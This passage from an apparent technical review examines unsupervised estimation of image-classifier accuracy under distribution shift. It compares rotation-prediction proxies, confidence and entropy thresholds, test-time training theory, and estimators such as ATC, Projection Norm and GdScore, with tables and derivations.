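On photographs, the straight line based on rotation had an RMSE of 2.68 points, compared with 8.62 for the one based on distance. Most of the improvement came from Caltech, where the distance line underestimated accuracy by 13.6 points and the rotation line by only 1.9, presumably because Caltech's plain backgrounds make both an object's orientation and its class easier to see.

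On digits, the RMSE fell only from 9.87 to 8.87. Both lines greatly underestimated accuracy on USPS, by 13.9 points with distance and 12.4 with rotation. Such similar errors from two different proxies suggest that the synthetic sets are partly at fault. Both experiments made these sets by pasting MNIST digits onto pieces of photographs, whereas USPS digits are handwritten on a plain background. A line fitted to digits on cluttered backgrounds may be too low for digits on plain ones. The synthetic sets can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and Zheng's small neural network, which used more than one number per test set, learned from sets of this kind and estimated accuracy on USPS almost perfectly.

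### Confidence and entropy thresholds

Deng and colleagues also compared the rotation line with two simpler rules that need no second task. One is the confidence rule that Deng and Zheng had tried, which takes the share of images with confidence above a threshold $\tau_1$ as the estimated accuracy. The other uses the entropy of the class probabilities,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \log s_k,$$

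which is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly over all $K$ classes. An image counts as correct if $H$ is below a threshold $\tau_2$.

Either rule can be wrong about individual images and still give an accurate estimate, if the wrong answers it counts as correct balance the correct answers it rejects. For example, with 12 classes, a network that gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.28, so a threshold of 0.3 counts its answer as correct even though it seems as likely to be wrong as right.

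The table gives the RMSE in points, with the best result for each group in bold.

| Method | SVHN and USPS | CIFAR-10.1 | Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.8 | 16.74 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 24.85 | 1.30 | 8.25 |
| Entropy below 0.2 | 22.97 | **1.05** | 5.82 |
| Entropy below 0.3 | 17.98 | 5.65 | **0.41** |
| Rotation line | **8.87** | 3.74 | 2.68 |

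Three of the four threshold rules beat the rotation line on CIFAR-10.1. On the three photograph sets, the entropy threshold of 0.3 had an error of 0.41 points, compared with 2.68 for the rotation line. Unlike the line, it also ranked the sets correctly, with estimates of 92.49% for Caltech, 88.50% for ImageNet and 86.21% for Pascal. The network's class probabilities therefore reflected differences between these sets that the rotation estimates did not reflect.

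Deng and colleagues reply, as Deng and Zheng had, that nobody can choose the threshold without labels from the new environment. The entropy threshold of 0.3 works very well on photographs but is the worst of the four rules on CIFAR-10.1. A confidence threshold of 0.9 does well on CIFAR-10.1 but is off by more than 8 points on photographs.

This reply is fair about picking the winner afterwards, but the comparison still gives the line an advantage. The line has two adjustable numbers, and Deng and colleagues fitted both on labelled synthetic sets. They could have chosen a threshold for each network on the same sets, but they mention choosing thresholds only as a possible improvement. Their table therefore compares a fitted method with unfitted ones. Even so, the fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 roughly matched the line outside the digit datasets, with errors of 3.00 and 2.81 points against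 the line's 3.74 and 2.68.

On digits, no single confidence threshold could bring the estimates for both SVHN and USPS within 10 points of the true accuracy. At a threshold of 0.8, the SVHN estimate is 10.6 points too high and the USPS estimate is 21.2 points too low. Lowering the threshold can only raise both estimates, which worsens the SVHN estimate, and raising it can only lower both, which worsens the USPS estimate. By the same reasoning, no entropy threshold could bring both within 17 points. The rotation line also did poorly on USPS, but it was within 2 points on SVHN, where the classifier gets fewer than a quarter of the digits right.

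### More natural sets and edited photographs

To check the COCO line further, Deng and colleagues applied it to four more natural test sets with different kinds of shift. The average error was 3.07 points, close to the 2.68 on the first three. This result is less impressive if the four sets have similar true accuracies, because a constant guess could then also have a small error.

They also edited the Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet photographs in ways they had not used to make the synthetic sets. Group A received Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture, and Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels. Group B received black specks and a smoothing filter. The edits lowered the classifier's true accuracy on every set, so the line's estimates could be tested against a real change.

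The error was 0.01 points on Caltech from group A, 2.95 on Caltech from group B and 6.35 on Pascal from group A. The 0.01 figure must be partly luck, since sampling error alone would normally be larger. Deng and colleagues argue that even the Pascal estimate gives a general idea of how the classifier behaves. That may be enough to flag a problem, but the Pascal error is as large as the whole range of true accuracy across the three unedited photograph sets.

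It is also unclear how new the edits were. The synthetic COCO sets already included several kinds of blur and impulse noise, which scatters black and white specks, so group B resembles damage in the sets used to fit the line. Cutout is a better test because it removes part of the object and leaves the rest sharp. A dog with its head blanked out may still be easy to recognise from its coat, even though its orientation is harder to judge. If only the legs remain, the orientation may be easier to judge than the class.

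Deng and colleagues suggest two ways to make the estimates more precise. One is to add the distance between the new images and the training images to the regression, alongside rotation accuracy. The other is to label a small number of images from the new environment and use them to adjust the regression line's prediction.

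## Why would the two accuracies rise and fall together?

The class head and the rotation head use the same features. Deng and colleagues conjecture that when images from a new environment make those features unreliable, both heads lose accuracy, by more in some environments than in others. They write that this "might be the reason" the two accuracies rise and fall together, but they did not test it.

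The two accuracies might also rise and fall together without shared features, because badly damaged images may be hard for any task. In that case, two separate networks, one for each task, might show the same correlation. If shared features are the cause, repairing them for one task should also help the other. Other researchers have run experiments of that kind, but to improve classifiers rather than to estimate accuracy.

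### A simple model that gives a straight line

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from Deng and colleagues. Suppose that a share $q$ of the images in an environment keeps usable features, and that the features of the rest are so spoiled that both heads guess. Let $A$ be the rotation accuracy on usable images and $B$ the classification accuracy on them, with $K$ equally common classes. Then

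$$a^{\text{rot}} = qA + \frac{1-q}{4}, \qquad a^{\text{cls}} = qB + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

Environments differ only in $q$. The left-hand equation gives $q = (a^{\text{rot}} - \tfrac14)/(A - \tfrac14)$, and putting this into the other one gives

$$a^{\text{cls}} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{B - 1/K}{A - 1/4}\left(a^{\text{rot}} - \frac14\right).$$

This is a straight line through the point where both heads perform at chance. If nearly all ordinary test images have usable features, $A$ and $B$ are the network's accuracies on the ordinary test set. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10 these are 0.913 and 0.948, so the slope is $(0.948 - 0.1)/(0.913 - 0.25) \approx 1.28$. The earlier example used this line to convert a rotation accuracy of 80% into an estimate of 80.4%.

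On CIFAR-100, the same type of network gets 75.20% of rotations and 74.55% of classes right, and the predicted slope is 1.47. Anyone who fits a line to synthetic test sets can compare its slope with this prediction.

The derivation assumes only that the same $q$ applies to both tasks, not that the heads share features. Two separate networks that failed on the same blurred images would also satisfy this assumption. A straight-line relationship between the two accuracies across synthetic sets therefore doesn't support the shared-feature explanation over the alternative that the same images are hard for both tasks.

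The assumption of a single $q$ fails when a shift harms one task more than the other. Let $q_r$ be the share of images with features usable for rotation and $q_c$ the share with features usable for classification. The line then converts $q_r$ into an estimate although the true accuracy depends on $q_c$, and the error is

$$\hat a - a^{\text{cls}} = (q_r - q_c)\left(B - \frac1K\right).$$

For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, each percentage point of difference between $q_r$ and $q_c$ adds about 0.85 points of error to the estimate. The estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was 3.74 points too high. If the fitted line was close to the one in the model, $q_r$ was about 4.4 points larger than $q_c$ on CIFAR-10.1, as one would expect from photographs that are a little harder to classify but not much harder to orient.

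A network may also give nearly all unreadable images the same answer instead of guessing evenly. A constant rotation answer is still right exactly a quarter of the time, because every image appears once at each of the four angles. But the accuracy of a constant class answer depends on how common that class is, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and could be 0% or 50% at a wildlife site.

The severity of the damage also matters. Mild blur might remove the coat texture that helps identify a dog but leave its outline, which is enough to tell which way up the dog is. Classification accuracy would then fall before rotation accuracy does, and the relation between them would be curved.

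### Repairing the features through the rotation task

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that the two tasks depend on common features. Sun, Wang and colleagues train a network on classification and rotation together, as Deng and colleagues later did, but they keep training it after deployment. For each test image, they make randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotate them, and take ten gradient steps on the shared layers to lower the rotation loss. The unchanged class head then classifies the image from the updated features.

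The standard version discards the update after each image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, so the network gradually adapts to its new environment. Neither version uses class labels from that environment.

The table gives classification accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 test images and on copies with the strongest level of corruption.

| Test images | Joint training, no update | Standard update | Online update |
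|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Brightness | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| JPEG compression | 71.3 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.5 | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.6 | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| Pixelation | 48.4 | 52.8 | 81.9 |

In these experiments the rotation loss can affect the class answers only through the shared layers. The gains therefore show that corruption had damaged features needed for classification, and that training on rotation partly repaired them. The gains are also evidence that many corrupted images still contain the information needed to classify them. On pixelated images, the online version removed about two thirds of the errors, which it could not have done if that information had been lost.

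The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10.1, a natural shift. The standard update raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1%, with about 16 more of the 2,000 images classified correctly.

Sun and colleagues also noticed that the fifth of test images with the highest rotation loss contained most of the classifier's mistakes. They mention this as a way to save computation and give no exact counts. Still, the overlap suggests that the two heads tend to fail on the same individual images, which correlations between whole test sets cannot show. The connection seems to depend on whether rotation is a sensible task for the images. On video frames, the standard update raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes unchanged, because their orientation against the sky is often impossible to tell.

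### When lowering one loss lowers the other

Sun and colleagues also worked out a condition under which the update helps. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the class and rotation losses on one image with respect to the network's weights. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that increases its loss fastest. A small step along $-g_r$ lowers the rotation loss. It also lowers the class loss if the inner product $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ is positive, meaning the gradients point in broadly the same direction.

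They illustrate this with a linear network that predicts two numbers, $y_1$ for the main task and $y_2$ for the self-supervised one. A shared matrix $S$ turns the input $x$ into features $Sx$, and the heads $v$ and $w$ turn these into the predictions $v^\top S x$ and $w^\top S x$. With squared-error losses, the inner product of the gradients with respect to $S$ is

$$\langle g_c, g_r \rangle = (y_1 - v^\top S x)(y_2 - w^\top S x)\,(v^\top w)\,\lVert x \rVert^2.$$

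It is positive if both predictions err in the same direction and the two heads weight the features similarly, so that $v^\top w > 0$. A single step of the right size then brings the main loss to zero. Computing that size requires knowing $y_1$, but any smaller step also reduces the loss.

Their theorem extends the result to other losses. It assumes that $\ell_c$ is convex and $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and that neither gradient is longer than $G$. If $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle > \epsilon$ for some positive $\epsilon$, one step of size $\eta = \epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the class loss. The core of the argument fits on one line:

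$$\ell_c(\theta - \eta g_r) \le \ell_c(\theta) - \eta \langle g_c, g_r\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_r\rVert^2 < \ell_c(\theta) - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta G^2}.$$

This line uses smoothness but not convexity, so a deep network's non-convex loss is less of an obstacle than the theorem's wording suggests. But networks with the usual kinked activation functions are not smooth everywhere. The guarantee also covers only one small step on one image, and it concerns the loss, which can fall without changing any prediction. A user can't check the condition, because $g_c$ depends on the correct class.

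Sun and colleagues tested whether the condition matters in a real network by computing the average inner product on each of the 75 test sets in CIFAR-10-C and comparing it with the improvement in accuracy. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. The severity of the corruption probably explains part of this correlation. Gradients tend to be longer where losses are larger, which increases a positive inner product, and badly corrupted sets also have more errors to remove. The cosine of the angle between the gradients would have been a stricter test because it ignores their lengths.

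The theorem describes what happens when the weights change and the image stays the same. Accuracy estimation has fixed weights and changing images, but a similar argument gives a reason to expect a correlation there. Suppose a shift disturbs an image's features by a small amount $\delta$, and let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to those features. The losses then change by about $h_c^\top \delta$ and $h_r^\top \delta$. If $\delta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the two changes is

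$$\frac{h_c^\top h_r}{\lVert h_c\rVert\,\lVert h_r\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Heads that rely on the features in similar ways would suffer together, and heads that rely on unrelated features would not. Real shifts are neither small nor random in direction, so this argument can't predict a value such as the 0.977 on CIFAR-10.

### Why rotation training can also fail

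Training on the self-supervised task can damage the classifier. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) showed this in *TTT++* with points that form two interlocking half-moons. The main task is to tell which moon a point belongs to, and the self-supervised task is to tell which side of a straight line it is on. A small network with a shared backbone solved both with over 99% accuracy. Liu and colleagues then moved and rotated all the points and trained the backbone further on the self-supervised task alone.

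Updating the backbone on the self-supervised task worked well after mild distribution shifts. After large ones, the benefit shrank quickly, and in one case the update pushed the decision boundary further from where it should have been. The updated backbone produced features that solved the self-supervised task but lay where the unchanged class head could not classify them correctly. One fix is to store the mean and covariance of the training features, the same statistics used in Deng and Zheng's distance, and penalise departures from them. Together with the self-supervised training, this raised accuracy in that case from 50% to 93%.

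On real images, rotation training did better. Liu and colleagues report that continued rotation training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 70.9% without adaptation to 85.7%. But recomputing the network's normalisation statistics on the new images, with no second task, gave 84.3%, so the rotation loss may have contributed little there. It seems to have contributed more on CIFAR-10.1, where recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 85.9%, while rotation training raised it to 89.0%.

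They also derived how accurate the classifier must be after adaptation. They assume that both tasks are solved perfectly in training, that the labels of the two tasks occur together equally often before and after the shift, and that adaptation restores the original distribution of features, both overall and for each self-supervised label. Let $Y_m$ be the main label and $Y_s$ the self-supervised one. The accuracy is then at least

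$$\sum_{s} P(Y_s = s)\,\max\left\{0,\; 2\left(\max_m P(Y_m = m \mid Y_s = s) - 0.5\right)\right\}.$$

If long training leaves the features with no information about the class beyond what the self-supervised label gives, the accuracy is exactly

$$\sum_{s} P(Y_s = s)\sum_m P(Y_m = m \mid Y_s = s)^2.$$

If there are two classes and the self-supervised label points to the correct one 90% of the time, the lower bound is 80% and the accuracy after complete overfitting is 82%.

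The result is very different for rotation labels, which are independent of the class because the experimenter chooses the angle. With ten equally common classes, every conditional probability is therefore 0.1. The lower bound is then 0%, and the accuracy after complete overfitting is 10%, the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows directly from their formulas.

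The connection between rotation and class must therefore come from the features, not the labels. The two tasks are connected if the network predicts orientation from the same parts of objects that identify them, as Gidaris and colleagues supposed. But a network could instead learn that the brightest side of a landscape photograph is usually the top. Its rotation accuracy might then stay high even in an environment where its classification accuracy fell sharply. The rotation loss does not prevent this, although joint training encourages features that serve both tasks.

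### Theory from 2025 and 2026

More recent theory turns gradient alignment into an explicit assumption. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study networks that keep adapting to a stream of unlabelled data. Let $\psi$ be the expected loss on the proxy task and $\ell$ the expected loss on the main task. They require that, near the initial weights,

$$\langle \nabla\psi, \nabla\ell\rangle \ge \alpha\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 - \zeta,$$

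where $\alpha > 0$ measures how well the proxy guides the main task and $\zeta \ge 0$ measures how far it can mislead. Under further conditions on the losses and the data, the time a network needs to recover from a shift is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$ when the proxy is well aligned, so doubling $\alpha$ cuts it to a quarter. A positive $\zeta$ leaves an error that more time can't remove. Once $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$ falls below $\zeta/\alpha$, the condition even allows the proxy's gradient to point the wrong way.

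A proxy of this kind is useful for large problems but unreliable for small ones. Similarly, the rotation line separated very hard test sets from easy ones but did not separate the three photograph sets from each other. Zhou and colleagues analysed adaptation, not estimation, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The experiments used Tent, which adapts a network by making its class predictions more confident, rather than a rotation task. On CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the measured alignment was positive and accuracy improved on all 15 corruptions. When successive images in the stream were strongly related, the alignment became negative and the network's performance collapsed. Alignment therefore depends on how the data arrive as well as on the choice of tasks.

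Three other papers from 2025 also study how a self-supervised task relates to the main task. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* uses information theory to derive upper and lower bounds on the main task's error, assuming that the self-supervised labels are related to the main labels only through the shared features. *CTA* aligns a self-supervised model with a classifier so that the classifier can use its features, then adapts the self-supervised model while the classifier stays frozen. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* scores 115 self-supervised tasks by their learnability, reliability and completeness, and finds that its predictions correlate highly with how well networks trained with those tasks classify CIFAR-10. These predictions help in choosing a task for training, but they do not establish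 whether the score on the task rises and falls with accuracy from one environment to another.

None of this guarantees that the two accuracies will always rise and fall together. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Sun and colleagues' theorem as a local sufficient condition and warns that optimising a plausible substitute may not improve performance on the task itself.

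### Raising rotation accuracy on purpose

Deng and colleagues found that high rotation accuracy goes with high classification accuracy. Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022) therefore reasoned, in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier*, that training for better rotation accuracy should produce a better classifier.

Their network has a class head, a rotation head and an auxiliary head that also predicts the class. Training alternates between two steps. The first minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}$, as in ordinary joint training. The second freezes the class head and minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ over the backbone and the auxiliary head, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary head's class loss. They intended the subtraction to cancel the class head's influence on the backbone,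 so that the features could be shaped more by rotation prediction. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

| Training | USPS | SVHN | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 60.85 | 22.25 | 83.30 |
| Classification and rotation | 64.82 | 19.74 | 85.05 |
| With the auxiliary head | 65.22 | 21.09 | 86.90 |

The auxiliary head improved on ordinary joint training in all three cases, by 0.40 points on USPS, 1.35 on SVHN and 1.85 on CIFAR-10.1. On SVHN, however, training on classification alone still did best. Boonlia and colleagues suggest that the SVHN images differ too much from the training digits, and acknowledge that a rotation head can hurt a classifier that shares features with it.

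These results are weak evidence that higher rotation accuracy causes higher classification accuracy. Boonlia and colleagues report no rotation accuracies, so readers can't tell whether the auxiliary head raised them. The step it adds doesn't include the rotation loss, so it can affect rotation accuracy only indirectly, if at all. They also report no repeated runs. On CIFAR-10.1 the standard error is about 0.8 points before counting variation between training runs, and that variation could account for much of the difference.

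### Why the fitted line may no longer hold

Training a classifier on rotation can invalidate the regression line, even if it improves the classifier. Each trained network needs its own line, and this training changes the network's weights to raise the rotation score.

The model with separate shares $q_r$ and $q_c$ shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 70% of the images at a new site have features usable for both tasks. DenseNet-40-12 would then have a classification accuracy of 69.3%, and the line would estimate it correctly. Now suppose training on rotation at the site raises $q_r$ to 90% and $q_c$ to 75%. True accuracy rises to 73.6%, but the estimate rises to 86.3%, which is almost 13 points too high. In a failure like the one in the half-moon experiment, the estimate could rise while true accuracy fell.

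If rotation accuracy is measured on images the network has just trained on, it will also partly reflect how well the network has fitted those images, just as accuracy on any training set does. Holding back some images from the new environment would avoid this, but the line relating the two accuracies was fitted to the old weights and could still be wrong.

A user can fit a new line after a single round of retraining, but this is impractical for online test-time training, where the weights change with every image. The standard version of test-time training keeps the original weights available, so the user can compute rotation accuracy before any update, but the resulting estimate is for the classifier without adaptation.

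*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the accuracy of networks that adapt during use. They point out that earlier estimators need labelled data or retraining, which is unrealistic in that setting. Their estimator compares the adapted network's prediction with its predictions when dropout switches off random parts of it, and takes frequent disagreement as a sign of low accuracy. It also corrects its estimate when adaptation has failed. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of four other estimators.

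## Do independent tests confirm the relation, and do other estimators do better?

Independent tests confirm that rotation accuracy and classification accuracy are correlated, but on corrupted images several other estimators usually follow classification accuracy more closely. The results on natural shifts conflict. Rotation accuracy correlated strongly with classification accuracy on paintings, sketches and product pictures. But on a set of natural shifts from ImageNet, lines fitted on corrupted images to predict classification accuracy from rotation accuracy were off by 11.5 points on average, worse than using the network's average confidence as the estimate.

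### Estimators that use the class probabilities

A classifier already outputs a confidence for every image, so the cheapest estimate of its accuracy is the average of those confidences,

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_k s_k(x_j).$$

If the classifier is calibrated on the new images, its average confidence equals its accuracy, apart from sampling error. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images, so average confidence usually overestimates accuracy.

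Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that the change in average confidence is more informative than its level. Let $a_0$ and $\mathrm{AC}_0$ be the accuracy and average confidence on labelled images from the original source. The difference of confidences is $\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{AC}_0 - \mathrm{AC}$, and the simplest estimate subtracts it from the known accuracy:

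$$\hat a = a_0 - \mathrm{DoC}.$$

Suppose a tumour detector has 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence at its original hospital, and 78% average confidence at a new one. Using average confidence as the estimate gives 78% accuracy at the new hospital. The difference of confidences (DoC) gives 70%, because it removes the 8 points of overconfidence seen at the original hospital. That is still too high if the detector is more overconfident at the new hospital, so Guillory and colleagues also use synthetic test sets to fit a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from DoC. If the line has a slope of 1.4 and passes through zero, a 10-point drop in confidence means a 14-point drop in accuracy, and the estimate becomes 66%.

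Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts the images on which the network is sure enough of its answer. It scores each image by its negative entropy, $u(x) = \sum_k s_k \log s_k$, which is higher for more certain predictions. On labelled images from the original source, the user chooses the threshold $t$ so that the share of images below it equals the error rate. The estimate for new images is then

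$$\hat a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[u(x_j) \ge t].$$

This supplies what the fixed thresholds in Deng and colleagues' comparison lacked, a way to choose the threshold without labels from the new environment.

The agreement method requires a second network, trained independently on the same task. It estimates accuracy as the share of new images that both networks assign to the same class. The estimate is too high if the networks often make the same mistake, such as classifying deer in snow as foxes.

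### Estimators that use weights, features or gradients

Yu and colleagues proposed Projection Norm, which measures how far a network's weights move when it learns from the new images:

1. The classifier predicts a class for each new image, and these predictions serve as labels, known as pseudo-labels.
2. A fresh copy of the pretrained network, from before it learned the task, trains on the new images with the pseudo-labels.
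3. A reference copy trains in the same way on an equal number of original training images.
4. The score is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights, $\lVert \theta_{\text{ref}} - \tilde\theta \rVert_2$. A larger distance predicts a lower accuracy.

Yu and colleagues motivate this with a linear model that has more weights than training examples. Suppose some weights $\theta_\star$ give the right answer on every input. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, $\hat\theta = P\theta_\star$, where $P$ projects onto the directions in which the training inputs vary. On $m$ new inputs, stacked in a matrix $\tilde X$, the loss is

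$$\frac{1}{m}\lVert \tilde X (I-P)\theta_\star\rVert_2^2.$$

This loss depends only on the part of $\theta_\star$ outside the training directions, while the model's outputs, $\tilde X P\theta_\star$, depend only on the part inside them. If new images vary in a way that the training images never did, the error can grow without changing the outputs or the confidence computed from them. The new variation does affect a model trained on the new images. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues increased this variation step by step. Test error and the linear version of Projection Norm both rose, but the confidence score did not change. A rotation head trained on the original images would presumably miss this error too.

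The Dispersion Score uses features instead of weights. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, introduced it after finding that distance from the training data can mislead. Two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 had almost the same Fréchet distance, 223.4 and 224.0, but a ResNet-50 was 61% accurate on one and 47% on the other. The Dispersion Score groups the new images by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups lie. With $m_k$ images in group $k$, a group average $\mu_k$ and an overall average $\bar\mu$, it is

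$$S = \log \frac{\sum_k m_k \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_k \rVert^2}{K-1}.$$

A higher score means better-separated groups and predicts higher accuracy. The tightness of each group was largely unrelated to accuracy.

GdScore uses gradients. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, give an image its predicted class as a pseudo-label if the confidence is above 0.5 and a random class otherwise. They then compute how strongly the resulting loss pulls on the weights of the class head. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of image $j$ and $\tilde y_j$ its pseudo-label, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

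$$g_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(s_k(x_j) - \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j = k]\right)h_j,$$

and the score is $\left(\sum_i |g_i|^{p}\right)^{1/p}$ over all the entries of all these gradients, with $p = 0.3$. An image with a confidence near 1 adds almost nothing, whereas an uncertain image with a random label can add much more. A large score therefore predicts a low accuracy. The main theorems behind the score cover only $p \ge 1$, so the value used in practice rests mostly on experiment.

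Several later estimators also use the class head's outputs. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the $M \times K$ table of class probabilities, and it is large when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. Optimal-transport estimators compute how much probability would have to move to make the network's predictions match the class proportions in the training data. Energy-based scores start from $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which depends on the overall size of the class scores $z_k$, information that softmax discards.

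| Estimator | Needed besides the classifier and the new images | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Nothing | Not needed |
| Difference of confidences | Labelled images from the original source | Optional |
| ATC | Labelled images from the original source | Not needed |
| Agreement | A second trained network | Not needed |
| Projection Norm | The pretrained weights and a training run for each test set | Needed |
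| Dispersion Score | Access to the features | Needed |
| GdScore | Access to the features and the class head | Needed |
| Rotation | A trained rotation head | Needed |

### Corrupted images

Yu and colleagues compared rotation with five other estimators on CIFAR images corrupted in 18 ways, each at five strengths. Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023 with 19 kinds of corruption, and added a version of Tiny-ImageNet with 15 kinds. For each network, both groups computed the R squared between each estimator's score and the true error across all the corrupted sets.

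The table gives averages over three networks. The columns marked 2022 come from Yu and colleagues, and the others from the 2023 paper and the 2024 paper on GdScore. A few of the averages printed in those two papers do not match the results for the individual networks, so the table uses recalculated averages.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C (2022) | CIFAR-100-C (2022) | CIFAR-10-C (2023–24) | CIFAR-100-C (2023–24) | Tiny-ImageNet-C (2023–24) |
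|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.816 | 0.866 | 0.840 | 0.897 | 0.817 |
| Agreement | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.785 | 0.926 | 0.592 |
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.935 | 0.699 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.926 | 0.946 | 0.712 |
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Dispersion Score | – | – | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| GdScore | – | – | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.976 |

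On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the two other groups confirmed the results of Deng and colleagues, whose correlations correspond to an R squared between 0.83 and 0.90, about what both groups found. On CIFAR-10, however, the original correlation of 0.977 corresponds to an R squared of 0.955, and neither group got above 0.87 with any network.

One possible reason is the choice of test sets. Most of Deng and colleagues' 500 sets combined changes of colour, brightness and angle, while the later comparisons used only the standard corruptions. The networks also differed, since Yu and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for only 20 passes over CIFAR-10.

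If true accuracy again has a standard deviation of 15 points across test sets, Yu and colleagues' figures imply a typical error on CIFAR-10 of 6.4 points for rotation, 4.4 for ATC and 3.8 for Projection Norm. On CIFAR-100, the errors would be 5.5, 3.7 and 2.5 points.

Rotation also had the lowest average rank correlation of the six estimators on both CIFAR collections. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.926, compared with 0.989 for ATC. Replacing the straight line with a curve that always rises would not have put rotation ahead, because such a curve leaves the order of the test sets unchanged.

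The exception is Tiny-ImageNet, where rotation beat average confidence, ATC and agreement. But this result calls for some caution, because the published R squared for ResNet-18 matches that for ResNet-50 to three decimals on each of rotation, average confidence, ATC and Fréchet distance. Two different networks are very unlikely to match so often, so one network's row in the results may be partly a copy of the other's.

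Projection Norm was accurate but slow. Xie and colleagues found that it took three to ten minutes per test set, depending on the network, while the Dispersion Score took about ten seconds. Projection Norm also needs many images. Yu and colleagues found that its R squared on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.942 with 1,000 images to 0.466 with 100. The Dispersion Score still worked well with 50 images from CIFAR-10-C.

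Yu and colleagues also tested the estimators on the language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rotation prediction does not apply to this task because sentences cannot be rotated.

### Whether rotation adds anything to the others

An estimator with larger errors can still be useful in combination with others if it errs on different test sets than they do. Yu and colleagues checked whether this happens for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For each estimator, they fitted a line predicting the true error from the estimator's value and took the residuals (the gaps between the line and the true error on each test set). They then correlated the residuals of each pair of estimators.

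Rotation's residuals correlated at 0.80 with those of agreement, 0.67 with those of average confidence, 0.65 with those of ATC and only 0.03 with those of Projection Norm. Rotation therefore tends to overestimate accuracy on the same test sets as the estimators that use class probabilities. This fits the linear model above, in which a change outside the training directions affects only Projection Norm. The residuals of average confidence and ATC correlated at 0.98, so the two are almost the same estimator.

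These correlations show how much a combination could gain. Let two fitted estimators have residual standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a residual correlation $c$. If the combined estimate gives weight $w$ to the first and $1-w$ to the second, its residual variance is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

$\sigma^2$ is $1 - R^2$ when measured as a share of the total variance in true error. For this network, $R^2$ was 0.903 for rotation, 0.934 for ATC and 0.978 for Projection Norm. The right-hand column below uses the weight that minimises the variance.

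| Combination | Residual correlation | R² of the better one alone | R² of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and ATC | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Rotation and Projection Norm | 0.03 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| ATC and Projection Norm | −0.19 | 0.978 | 0.986 |

As a check, the same formula gives 0.982 for a plain average of ATC and Projection Norm, matching the value Yu and colleagues measured. Adding rotation to ATC barely helps. Adding it to Projection Norm helps slightly, but adding ATC instead helps more and needs no extra head. These best weights were also chosen using the test sets on which the combination is judged, so a user should expect somewhat worse results.

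### Attacked images

Yu and colleagues also tested the estimators on images altered by adversarial attacks. They fitted each estimator's line on CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict the error on the attacked images. Under the strongest attack, the classifier got every image wrong. Average confidence, entropy and ATC all predicted an error below zero, because the attack had made the classifier confident in its wrong answers. Projection Norm predicted an error of 28.1%.

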